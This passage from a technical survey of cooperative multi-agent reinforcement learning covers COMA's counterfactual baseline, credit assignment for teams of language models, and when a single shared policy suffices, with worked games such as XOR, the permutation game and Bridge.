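Each agent draws its action using only its own history, so when the state, the histories and the teammates' actions are fixed, $u^a$ still has probability $\pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)$. The baseline $b^a$ is then a constant, and its contribution to the policy gradient averages to zero over $u^a$, as it does for an ordinary baseline in single-agent learning. This holds for every combination of state, histories and teammates' actions, so the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline does depend on $\pi^a$, but the algorithm doesn't differentiate through it. COMA can therefore use the aristocrat utility's average without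 the circularity that arises in value-based methods.

The result still holds when agents share weights. The baselines then change the gradient by

$$-\sum_a \mathbb{E}\big[b^a(s, \mathbf{u}^{-a})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u^a \mid \tau^a)\big].$$

Each agent's action probabilities sum to one for any value of $\theta$, so each term is individually zero. This remains true when $\pi_\theta$ takes an agent index as input.

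The example shows this. If both agents use the same weight $x$, the true gradient is 2, and both kinds of advantage give 2 on average. But when one agent chooses A and the other B, the team advantage produces no update, because it multiplies two opposite gradients by the same −1.5. COMA's update in that case is $(-3.5)(-0.5) + (0.5)(0.5) = 2$, which makes B more likely. The variance of the update falls from 5.13 with the team advantage to 1.13 with COMA.

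An inaccurate critic can still push the policy in the wrong direction, because the baseline cancels but the expected gradient depends on the critic's estimates $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$ for the joint actions the team takes. The proof also fails if an agent sees a teammate's current action before choosing its own.

### What the convergence lemma covers

Once the baseline has dropped out, the agents' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the joint action. COMA's expected gradient is therefore the ordinary policy gradient for a single learner that picks joint actions, and an existing convergence proof for single-agent actor–critic methods applies. The lemma in the COMA paper states that

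$$\liminf_{k \to \infty} \|\nabla J\| = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

so the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero as the number of updates $k$ grows. The main conditions are:

- The policy is differentiable in its weights.
- The critic and the policy both learn slowly enough, and the policy learns much more slowly than the critic.
- The critic has a form compatible with the policy, which in the standard theory means that it is linear in the gradient of the policy's log-probability.
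- The critic learns by TD(1), which uses complete observed returns as targets.

The COMA experiments used a deep critic and targets that partly relied on its own estimates, so the lemma doesn't strictly cover them. A zero gradient also doesn't imply that the joint policy is the best one. In the three-action game from Son and colleagues, two agents that both choose B earn 0 when they could earn 8, but neither can do better by switching alone.

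Another problem is that the proof treats the joint policy as depending on the state, whereas the agents act on their histories. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls COMA's state-only critic incorrect and illustrates the problem with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Agents can open a door or listen for the tiger, though what they hear is unreliable. Hearing the tiger on the left ten times makes the agents' situation much better but doesn't change the state. A critic that receives only the state therefore assigns no benefit to listening, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that receives both the histories and the state avoids this bias, and Amato reports that such critics often perform best.

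### One output for each of an agent's actions

COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs, along with the state, the agent's own observation and the agent's index, and returns a value for each action the agent could have taken. On SMAC's 3s5z map, which has eight agents with 14 action slots each, it would need 14 outputs, while a network with one output per joint action would need about 1.5 billion. The baseline is the sum of the critic's values weighted by the policy's probabilities. The critic needs only one pass per agent and can process all eight agents in a single batch.

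During training, only the output for the action that the agent took has a target. COMA uses TD($\lambda$), which averages targets of different lengths:

$$y^{(\lambda)} = (1 - \lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G^{(n)}.$$

$G^{(n)}$ is the discounted sum of the next $n$ rewards plus the target network's estimate of the remaining return. With the paper's $\lambda = 0.8$, the one-step target has a weight of 0.2, the two-step target 0.16 and the three-step target 0.128.

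That step does not directly correct the other 13 outputs, although the baseline uses them all. They become accurate only if the agent takes those actions in similar situations at other times. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) states explicitly that the baseline measures an agent's contribution accurately only if the agent has tried each action often enough in that state.

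Researchers disagree about how well the critic scales to large teams. Its inputs grow only linearly with the number of agents, but Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) object in *COSAC* that it must still learn values for exponentially many combinations of actions. The COMA researchers tried splitting the critic into parts for individual agents and concluded that exploration was a greater limitation than the centralised critic, although the largest team they tested had five units.

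COMA usually treats agents as alike in three ways. They have the same action set, which fixes the number of outputs and the format of the teammates' actions. They receive the same team reward, so a single critic can predict the return for every agent. They also share one policy network, with an agent index. Only the team reward is essential to the method. The advantage formula allows each agent to have its own policy and action set, and the proof holds for separate weights as well as shared ones.

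### When the agents' actions differ

If agents have different actions, the critic can have a separate output layer for each action set, or it can use padded outputs and a mask. In both cases, the baseline should cover only the actions available to the agent:

$$b^a = \sum_{u' \in U^a_t} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big),$$

where $U^a_t$ is the set of available actions at time $t$ and the probabilities sum to one over that set. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a related baseline in exactly this way, over valid actions with a renormalised policy.

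Suppose two available actions are equally likely and have values of 2 and 4, while an unused third slot has a value of 30. The correct baseline is 3, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the code uses unmasked probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the baseline becomes 8.4 and the advantages become −6.4 and −4.4. Each update then makes the action the agent took less likely, even if it was the better one. The expected gradient is still correct if the policy's own gradient uses the mask, because even a wrong baseline cancels on average. But the extra noise can easily hide the difference of 2 between the actions' values.

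For exploration, the original COMA policy gave every action a probability of at least $\epsilon/|U|$, with $\epsilon$ falling from 0.5 to 0.02 over 750 training episodes. With a mask, $\epsilon$ has to be divided among the available actions only.

With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the sum becomes an integral. The COMA paper suggests estimating the integral from random samples, or choosing a policy and critic for which it has an exact formula. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* instead uses the older idea of comparing an action with a default, but learns the default during training.

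### The original StarCraft experiments

The COMA experiments predate SMAC and used the original StarCraft. Both sides had the same units: three Marines, five Marines, five Wraiths (a flying unit), or two Dragoons and three Zealots. Each method had 35 training runs. Training paused every 100 episodes for 200 test battles, and the table gives mean win rates in per cent over the final 1,000 test battles.

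| Method | 3 Marines | 5 Marines | 5 Wraiths | 2 Dragoons, 3 Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |
| Independent critic, V | 47 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| Independent critic, Q | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| Central critic, V | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Central critic, Q and V | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

The independent critics use only one agent's history. The central V critic estimates the value of the state and gives every agent the same advantage. The method with both Q and V also uses the joint action, but subtracts $V(s)$ instead of the counterfactual baseline, so comparing it with COMA is the most direct test of COMA's main idea. COMA beat it by 4, 10, 6 and 8 points. With three Marines, the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

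COMA won 81% to 87% of battles on the maps with one unit type but only 47% on the mixed map. The mixture of units may have contributed to the drop, but the experiments can't establish this. Every other learned method also did badly on the mixed map, winning between 19% and 39%, so the counterfactual baseline doesn't explain the drop. COMA's lead over the closest alternative was about as large there as on the other maps.

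Giving different units the same policy didn't limit the team to 47%. Under the hand-written rule, every unit runs into range and then attacks one enemy at a time until it dies, and this won 63% on the same map. The learned methods all shared one policy network, which received an index and could have treated Dragoons and Zealots differently, but they failed to find a policy at least as good as this simple rule.

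Two other features of the experiments may have mattered. The researchers roughly tuned the training settings on the five-Marine map and then used them on every map. Only one map was mixed, and it differed from the others in its units' weapons and shields as well as in having two unit types. Isolating the effect of mixing units would require an experiment with separate networks, or with several mixed and uniform maps of similar difficulty.

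Later results make the mixture look less important. *Decomposed Soft Actor Critic Method for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which COMA won no battles on 3s5z or 3s_vs_5z. The paper lists both as maps with heterogeneous agents, but the team on 3s_vs_5z consists of three Stalkers.

### Why other methods overtook COMA

Amato describes COMA as very influential but little used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. One possible reason is that COMA's advantage still varies with the teammates' actions. In the two-action example, agent 1's advantage for choosing A is −0.5 if agent 2 chooses A and −3.5 if it chooses B. An accurate critic that sees only agent 1's action would average over agent 2's choices and always give −2 for A and 2 for B. The gradient estimate would then be 1 on every play, with no variance. Such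 a critic becomes outdated when agent 2's policy changes, but COMA's dependence on agent 2's action adds variance to the gradient estimate.

COMA also needs good value estimates for actions the agent didn't take. MAPPO's critic estimates only a state value, and its advantage comes from observed rewards. Clipping lets MAPPO make several updates from the same batch. MAPPO did far better than COMA on SMAC without any counterfactual credit, so stable and efficient training seems to have mattered more than individual credit on those maps. But the two methods differ in too many ways to say which change mattered most.

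Pu and colleagues tested counterfactual credit more directly by adding it to a method that combines individual values linearly, with state-dependent weights. It made little difference on 8m, 1c3s5z and 3s5z. The difference was larger on 3s_vs_5z, which they took as evidence that credit matters more on hard maps. But some training runs on that map reached win rates of up to 90% while others stayed at zero, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They concluded that counterfactual advantages are "not always effective".

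Their choice of critic may explain the small effect. If the team value is $\sum_i k_i(s)\, Q_i(\tau^i, u^i) + c(s)$, everything except agent $a$'s own term cancels in the counterfactual advantage:

$$A^a = k_a(s)\Big[Q_a(\tau^a, u^a) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q_a(\tau^a, u')\Big].$$

The teammates' actions no longer affect it. But the version without counterfactual credit already averaged exactly over each agent's actions, so its gradient contained the same information.

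### Counterfactual credit for teams of language models

Recent work has revived counterfactual credit for teams of language models that answer a question together and receive one reward for the final answer. COMA's baseline doesn't carry over directly because each action is now a complete message, and there are too many possible messages to list. However, researchers can often rerun a text conversation from the middle, which they couldn't do with a StarCraft battle.

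Li and colleagues use a form of difference reward. In their two-agent team, a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the team's answer minus the reward when the Solver answers alone, so the default action is to send no message. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit. Subtracting the solo reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the Solver's solo answer doesn't depend on the Thinker's current message. The Solver needs a different signal, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

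This credit raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models tested, compared with a shared reward under the same learning algorithm. On the smaller AMC23 set, it raised one model's accuracy from 25% to 35% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. It also used more computation, since each solo answer needs scoring.

Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, whereas COMA compares the action it took with others it might have taken. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a comparison like COMA's in *The Trace Is the State*, using a method called C3. They stop a conversation just before an agent speaks, sample several messages from that agent and let the team finish from each one. A message's advantage is its average reward minus the average for the other messages. If they sample two plans, and the team answers correctly in three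 of four continuations after one and in one of four after the other, the plans have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. COMA would keep the teammates' actions fixed, but C3 lets later agents respond to the changed message, so the advantage includes the message's effect on them.

They also tested how well a learned critic ranks messages. C3's ranking, based on four continuations per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations per message. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and training it on four times as much data still left it below C3. COMA depends on a critic for this kind of comparison, although the critic in this test scored whole messages rather than a short list of actions.

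In training, a two-agent team using C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, against 74.5% with a shared score and 69.3% with MAPPO. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and the shared score both reached 93.4%. C3 requires the saved text to contain everything that affects the rest of the conversation. If an agent has changed an outside database, for example, restoring the text doesn't undo the change.

Credit is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each opening message into two halves and compared how the halves ranked the messages. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the longest chain, the opening message made almost no difference to the final answer, so there was little to rank. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes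 that the computation needed also grows with the length of the conversation and the number of messages.

Deshmukh and colleagues avoid both the critic and the extra reward calls. Their method, COSAC, is for agents that act in a fixed order and see what came before. It extends the aristocrat utility to such teams by defining agent $k$'s credit as the change in expected reward caused by its action, including the effect on later agents:

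$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid u^1, \dots, u^k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid u^1, \dots, u^{k-1}].$$

To estimate this, COSAC uses a single regression on the batch to fit the team reward as a sum of one term per agent. It then samples how later agents would respond to agent $k$'s action and uses the fitted terms to predict the reward.

The sum reintroduces VDN's limitation. In the two-action game, where neither agent sees the other's choice, the best additive fit makes B worth 4 more than A for each agent. When agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, their credits are −2 and 2 instead of COMA's −3.5 and 0.5. Adding terms for pairs of agents removes the error in this game. Deshmukh and colleagues tested such terms on a similar game.

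Even with the plain sum, advantage estimates can be much less noisy than those based on a shared reward. In simulated teams of 16 agents, COSAC's estimates had a mean squared error 30 times lower than those of a method that gives every agent the same credit. For language-model teams, Deshmukh and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost during training compared with the best achievable. COSAC's regret was 61% lower than that of shared credit on Python coding problems, and 17% lower than that of the best competing critic-free method on science questions.

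## When one policy for every agent is enough, and when it fails

A shared network with an agent index can represent any set of separate policies, so the reward losses described in this section mostly occur in shared networks without one. Some teams lose nothing by leaving the index out, because their agents' situations always differ enough to determine what each agent should do. In other tasks, the best shared policy without an index earns only half of the achievable reward, and in some it earns almost none.

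### Homogeneous Markov games

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, describe a class of tasks in which sharing costs nothing. Agents may have individual rewards, but the team's aim is to maximise their average. A task belongs to the class if it meets three conditions:

- All agents have the same actions, and the state is a list of local states $s = (s^1, \dots, s^n)$, one per agent, all from the same set.
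- If the agents swap local states and actions, the game goes on as before and their rewards swap too. This is the reordering condition from earlier, with a matching condition on rewards.
- Each agent observes the whole state from its own point of view, and agents that swap local states also swap observations.

Their theorem is that the best shared policy then earns as much as the best set of separate policies:

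$$\max_{\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n} J(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \dots, \pi).$$

The proof starts from an optimal plan. If agents 1 and 2 swap local states, the game is the same except for their names, so the plan can have them swap actions too. Agent 2 then sees what agent 1 saw before the swap and does what agent 1 did. Repeating this for every pair of agents and every state makes each agent's action depend only on its observation, so one policy is enough for all of them.

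In one illustration, three agents stand in a row, each behind a triangle that points up or down. If the number of upward triangles is even, the team earns a reward of 1 when every agent moves the way its own triangle points. If the number is odd, every agent must move the opposite way. The agents often need different actions, but they can all follow the same policy because each agent sees all three triangles and knows which one is its own. A more realistic example is Cooperative Navigation, in which $n$ agents spread out to cover $n$ landmarks and each sees the others' positions relative to itself.

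The theorem needs an extra assumption, such as that no two agents ever have the same local state. Robots in continuous space usually satisfy this, since they can't occupy the same point. If two agents do have the same local state, swapping them changes nothing, and the proof then requires both to choose each action with the same probability, which an optimal plan might not allow. Suppose two agents start in identical situations and earn 1 only if they choose different actions. This game meets all three conditions, yet no shared policy can earn more than 0.5 on average.

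With three or more agents, the third condition is also too strong as written. Swapping agents 2 and 3 must leave agent 1's observation unchanged, but if that observation determined the full state, the swap would change it. For the proof, it is enough that agent 1's observation determines its own local state and which local states its teammates have. It doesn't have to determine which teammate has which state. Researchers still use the definition, and *MASkillBlender* (2026), for example, applies it to teams of humanoid robots.

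The theorem concerns the best policy that exists, but sharing can still affect which policy training finds. Chen and colleagues tested a soft form of sharing, in which agents keep separate networks but repeatedly average their weights. Averaging always helped when the agents learned to communicate sparingly. When every agent communicated with every other, averaging sometimes made results worse, as on a predator–prey task. Chen and colleagues suggest that similar policies explore less and so reach poorer local optima.

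### Local optima in symmetric teams

Gradient methods usually find a local optimum at best. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove that when a team's agents are interchangeable and share one reward, a local optimum of the shared policy is a Nash equilibrium. This means that if no small change to the shared policy raises the expected reward, no single agent can raise it by changing its own policy, however large the change.

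To see why, suppose that one agent could gain $g > 0$ by switching to action $u$. Now let each of the $n$ agents switch to $u$ with a small probability $p$. Exactly one of them switches with probability of about $np$, and two or more switch with a probability proportional to $p^2$. The expected reward therefore changes by

$$np\,g + O(p^2),$$

which is positive when $p$ is small enough. The shared policy could then have improved through a small change that kept all the agents alike, so it wasn't a local optimum.

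This also rules out the problem described earlier, in which two agents' opposite gradients cancel. In a symmetric team without an index, the agents' expected gradients are equal, so they sum to zero only if each is zero.

Interchangeable agents don't have to start in the same place or be of the same type. If every robot is equally likely to get any starting position and body type, choosing a policy before these are known is a symmetric problem. Agents also don't all have to be interchangeable with one another. Emmons and colleagues describe four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach its own butler and the two next to it. Each group is worth 2 points if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can't get drink. If all four butlers share a policy, the best they can do is hold drink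 with probability 0.586, for an expected total of 6.63. If only opposite corners share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which earns the maximum of 8.

Suppose a shared policy has reached a local optimum, and each agent is then given its own copy to improve. Retraining one agent while the others stay fixed can't raise the team's reward, so at least two agents have to change.

The proof treats a policy as a table of probabilities that training can adjust freely. Emmons and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't carry over directly to some policies with continuous actions, such as Gaussian ones, because these can't move a little probability onto a single action. If a policy is only close to a local optimum, the amount one agent could gain by changing its own policy is at most proportional to the distance from that optimum.

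### Why a shared optimum can be unstable

A Nash equilibrium only rules out improvements by one agent at a time. Suppose two self-driving taxis can each drive passengers home or to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same one. Let the taxis choose work with probabilities $\tfrac12 + x$ and $\tfrac12 + y$. The expected reward is then

$$\tfrac32 - 2xy.$$

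With a shared policy, $x = y$, so the best choice is $x = y = 0$, which earns 1.5. If only one taxi changes its policy, $x$ or $y$ is still zero, so the reward stays at 1.5. But if both change in opposite directions, say to $x = 0.1$ and $y = -0.1$, the reward rises to 1.52. It reaches 2 when one taxi always drives to work and the other always drives home.

Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. Except in games with certain kinds of ties, agents can improve on a locally optimal shared policy by making small, separate changes to their policies if and only if the shared policy involves random choices. To see how often random choices are optimal, they generated games with random payoffs for two to five players with two to five actions each. The best shared policy they found was random, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of these games. In games where the highest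 payoffs always go to players who choose the same action, the best shared policy they found was always deterministic.

Sharing a policy can rule out the best solution while lowering the reward only slightly. Emmons and colleagues give an example with ten robots and three actions. The team gets a reward of 1 if all ten choose A, $1 + \epsilon$ if exactly one chooses B and the other nine choose C, and 0 otherwise. Robots with a shared policy could try for the higher reward by each choosing B 10% of the time and C otherwise, but they would succeed in only $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of attempts. For small $\epsilon$ they do better by always choosing A, which gives them only $\epsilon$ less than the best possible reward.

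Private information can also make up for part of the loss. In another of their examples, two robots want a resource that only one can use. It is worth 6 to the team if the robot that gets it has a high need and 4 if that robot has a low need. Each robot knows only its own need, and the two levels are equally likely. If both robots are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. A single aggressive robot takes it, and two aggressive robots destroy it. The best shared policy is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability $p$ when it is high. This earns

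$$5 + \tfrac12 p - \tfrac32 p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 1/6$, with a value of 5.04. If only robot 1 is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, the team earns 5.25. Sharing therefore costs 4% of the reward. Emmons and colleagues report 4.28 for the shared policy, which would make the loss much larger, but their calculation values every outcome with two cautious robots at 4, even when both have a high need.

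### The XOR game

Subtracting 1 from the taxis' rewards gives the XOR game, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". Two agents each choose A or B and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses this game to examine both parameter sharing and value decomposition.

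If the agents share a policy without an index and choose A with probability $\alpha$, they earn

$$2\alpha(1 - \alpha) \le \tfrac12.$$

The best shared policy chooses A or B with equal probability. A deterministic shared policy always earns 0, which matters for value-based methods because their trained agents act deterministically. Giving the network each agent's index as an input solves the problem completely, because the network can learn to choose A for agent 1 and B for agent 2. Separate networks can also learn this.

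Policy-gradient training also reaches this solution when the agents have separate weights. If the agents choose A with probabilities $\tfrac12 + x$ and $\tfrac12 + y$, the expected reward is $\tfrac12 - 2xy$. Gradient ascent shrinks the sum of $x$ and $y$ and makes their difference grow exponentially, until one agent always chooses A and the other always chooses B. Only agents that start with exactly equal probabilities get stuck at an expected reward of 0.5, and random starting weights or noisy gradient estimates prevent that in practice. Fu and colleagues base their convergence proof on a similar property of noisy gradient methods.

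The permutation game extends XOR to $n$ agents with $n$ actions each. The team earns 1 only if every agent chooses a different action. The best shared policy without an agent index picks all actions with equal probability and succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$, which is 0.22 for three agents, 0.09 for four and 0.0004 for ten. HyperMARL measured conflicting gradients in a similar task, but one that gave partial reward when only some of the choices differed.

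Separate policies can solve the permutation game, but each trained team learns only one of the game's $n!$ solutions. Fu and colleagues also trained policies in which agents choose in turn and see earlier choices. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward, and one such policy learned to use all 24. These policies require agents to communicate their actions as they act, so execution is not decentralised.

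### Value decomposition on the XOR game

Fu and colleagues prove that no method satisfying IGM, the condition that the agents' separate best actions form the best joint action, can represent the XOR rewards exactly. If agent 1's individual value is higher for A than for B, agent 1 chooses A in every best joint action. That excludes (B, A), even though it earns 1, the same as (A, B). If both agents value A and B equally, all four joint actions must be equally good, which is also wrong. The proof doesn't depend on the agents sharing a network, so giving them separate weights doesn't help.

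But the team only needs to choose one of the two winning pairs, which doesn't require a correct value for every joint action. Whether QMIX would choose one depends on how it approximates the rewards, which we can work out by hand. QMIX can represent any team value that never falls when an individual value rises. The table gives the functions of this kind with the smallest squared error when all four joint actions count equally. In one column, agent 1 ranks A first and agent 2 ranks B first, while in the other both rank A first.

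| Joint action | True reward | Fit with opposite rankings | Fit with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B, A | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B, B | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total squared error | | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Agents choose | | A, B | A, A |
| Team earns | | 1 | 0 |

With opposite rankings, A, B must have the highest value and B, A the lowest. The closest fit gives A, B its correct value of 1 and assigns the other three their average, 1/3. With the same ranking, A, A must be at least as high as A, B and B, A, so the closest fit assigns these three their average, 2/3, and gives B, B a value of 0.

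The two fits have the same error, so QMIX's training loss does not favor the one that leads to a win. Agents that share a network without an agent index have identical individual values, so they rank the actions the same way and always lose. With an index or separate networks, they can rank the actions the same way or differently, and the outcome depends on the initial weights.

VDN and QPLEX give different results. VDN's best additive fit assigns 0.5 to every joint action, with an error of 1, and leaves each agent indifferent between A and B. QPLEX can get arbitrarily close to the true rewards if the agents rank the actions in opposite orders. For example, it can value (A, B) at 1, (B, A) at just under 1 and both losing pairs at 0. If the agents rank the actions in the same order, its error can't fall below 2/3. The proof that value decomposition can't represent XOR therefore holds for QPLEX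 only in a narrow sense, because QPLEX can choose a winning pair and value every joint action almost correctly.

These calculations assume that all joint actions are equally common in the data. In ordinary Q-learning, agents mostly take the actions they currently rank first, and this changes which fit is better. Suppose both agents rank A first but choose at random 10% of the time. About 90% of the data then comes from the pair A, A, which gives zero reward. Weighted by frequency, the error of QMIX's best fit is 0.086 if both agents keep ranking A first and 0.045 if agent 2 switches to B. Once the agents have opposite rankings, most of the data comes from the winning pair. Keeping those rankings gives an error of 0.002, and going back to the same ranking would raise it to 0.045. Training on this data therefore moves the agents towards a winning pair and keeps them there, provided the network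 can give them different rankings.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues also show that representation limits alone don't make value decomposition fail on XOR. When VDN, QMIX and QPLEX were fitted to all four joint actions equally, none of them reached zero error. When trained with ordinary exploration, however, all three learned to value one of the winning pairs at about 1. Their values for other joint actions were often wrong, but the agents still chose correctly.

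### The Bridge game

Longer tasks can give agents several chances to break a tie. In Fu and colleagues' Bridge game, two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to reach each other's starting points. They can't pass each other, so one has to step aside and wait. At every time step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. The observations are processed to make the two ends look alike, so neither agent can tell from its starting observation whether it should wait.

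The table gives average rewards over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | −1.18 | 0.70 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 | 1.30 |
| Policy gradient, shared without an index | −0.64 | 0.02 |
| Policy gradient, shared with an index | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Best possible | −0.48 | |

The network without an index received a penalty a third larger than necessary, a smaller relative loss than in the XOR game. Once one agent steps aside at random, the shared policy can treat the two differently. If the agents could repeat the XOR game until their actions differed, tossing a coin would take two attempts on average. Symmetry would then add only one step on average, whereas it halves the expected reward in a single attempt.

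Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results of QMIX and QPLEX to limits on what these methods can represent, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. If trained value-based agents share weights and have mirror-image observations, they make the same move at every step and never get past each other, even when $Q_{tot}$ can represent any function. The large standard deviations suggest that the outcome varied a lot between runs.

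### How much reward can sharing lose?

The most frequently quoted argument against sharing comes from Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An even number of agents, $n$, each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round. All other joint actions earn nothing. If every agent chooses 0 with the same probability $\theta$, the expected reward is

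$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1 - \theta)^{n/2} \le \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

Separate policies can earn 1, so the best shared policy earns only $2/2^n$ of the optimum. For ten agents that is 0.002. (Chen, Li and Zhang repeat this result but list only one of the two winning splits, which would halve the value to $1/2^n$.)

The calculation is correct, but the loss depends on two features of the example. One is that the policy does not take the agent's index as input. With the index, a shared network can output 0 for agents 1 to 5 and 1 for agents 6 to 10, and the team earns the full reward. This requires very little network capacity because the index weights only need to be positive for one half of the team and negative for the other.

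The other feature is that only two of the possible even splits earn anything. With ten agents there are 252 ways for five to choose 0 and five to choose 1, and the reward leaves out 250 of them. If every even split earned 1, a shared policy that tossed a coin would earn

$$\binom{n}{n/2}\frac{1}{2^n} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

which falls much more slowly as the team grows.

| Agents | Only two splits earn the reward | Every even split earns the reward |
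|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.176 |
| 100 | $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ | 0.080 |

With more than two agents, the original game isn't symmetric. If agents 1 and 10 swap actions, a winning joint action becomes a losing one. The reward depends on which half each agent belongs to, and most of the exponential loss comes from not giving the shared policy that information. If the agents are interchangeable, as they are when every even split earns the reward, the loss in this game is still large but no longer exponential. Symmetric tasks can also have exponential losses. In the permutation game, $n!/n^n$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-n}$ even though every agent is interchangeable, because the agents need $n$ different roles instead of two.

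Kuba and colleagues looked for the effect in training by comparing shared and separate weights in HATRPO, their method for updating agents one at a time, on simulated robots whose joints they divided among two or six agents. Sharing led to worse final policies, and the gap was larger with six agents. They present this as support for the proposition, but these agents, unlike those in the game, weren't interchangeable, because different joints of a robot do different jobs. Sharing also breaks an assumption behind HATRPO's guarantee of steady improvement, which could lower performance on its own. Two tasks are too few to show how the loss grows with team size.

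### When an index can't assign the roles

An index works well in a team with fixed members, but it is less useful when agents meet at random. Suppose all the self-driving cars in a fleet use one policy, and two of them meet in a corridor where one has to give way. If each car's role depends only on its own index, some cars always give way and the others always go first. In any group of three, at least two have the same role, and those two will get stuck when they meet. The cars could instead compare serial numbers and let the lower one go first, but each would have to learn the other's number.

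Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of self-driving cars from one company blocking each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots. They argue that cars with identical strategies can't take different roles in a symmetric situation. This holds if the strategies are deterministic and the situation is exactly symmetric, but real encounters are rarely that symmetric, so the deadlocks may have had other causes as well.

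Qi and colleagues' solution requires no communication. Each agent keeps a number, its opinion, that measures how strongly it favours one of the possible outcomes. It estimates the other agent's opinion from that agent's movements and adjusts its own in response. The adjustment rule amplifies small differences, so if one car begins to pull aside, the other soon commits to going first. Two agents with the same strategy can therefore end up in different roles, and which one gives way depends on how the encounter unfolds. However, two perfectly mirrored agents with no noise in their sensors or movements would stay mirrored, because there would be no difference to amplify. The analysis is also restricted to two agents.

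### Breaking symmetry with random numbers

Randomness can directly provide the difference that identical agents lack. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) builds on Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous computers can't break symmetry with a deterministic procedure. Later theoretical work found that random bits solve the problem if the computers can share them. Each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, then all agents use the same rule to assign roles based on how the numbers rank. In XOR, for example, the agent with the higher number could choose A and the other B.

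This differs from letting each agent choose its action at random, because the agents see the outcome of the draw before they act. The only way to fail is for two agents to draw the same number. If each of $n$ agents draws $k$ random bits, they all get different numbers with probability

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{i}{2^k}\right).$$

Patil and colleagues prove that this is also the highest probability with which identical agents can solve the permutation game using $k$ shared bits each. For two agents, the probability is 0.5 with one bit each, no better than choosing actions by coin toss, and 0.999 with ten bits each. For ten agents with ten bits each, it is 0.957, compared with 0.0004 for independent random choices.

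The Diamond Attention network builds this ranking into a shared policy. At every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and sends it to the others. The network then uses attention, a weighted average over a variable number of inputs, to combine information about teammates and about tasks such as landmarks or enemies. Each agent leaves out teammates with lower numbers than its own, so the agent with the highest number considers no teammates, the second-highest considers one, and the lowest considers them all. Two agents in identical situations therefore process different inputs and can act differently, even with the same weights.

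After training, Diamond Attention succeeded every time on the XOR game, both with two players and two actions and with three of each. MAPPO and QMIX with shared policies never succeeded when agents always took their highest-ranked action. When agents sampled actions at random, they succeeded 50% of the time with two players and 22% with three, as the formula $n!/n^n$ predicts for $n$ players and $n$ actions. In the same results, the Multi-Agent Transformer also reached 100%, although Patil and colleagues describe Diamond Attention as the only method that did. The Transformer's agents choose in a fixed order and see earlier choices, so they don't need random numbers, but someone has to set the order.

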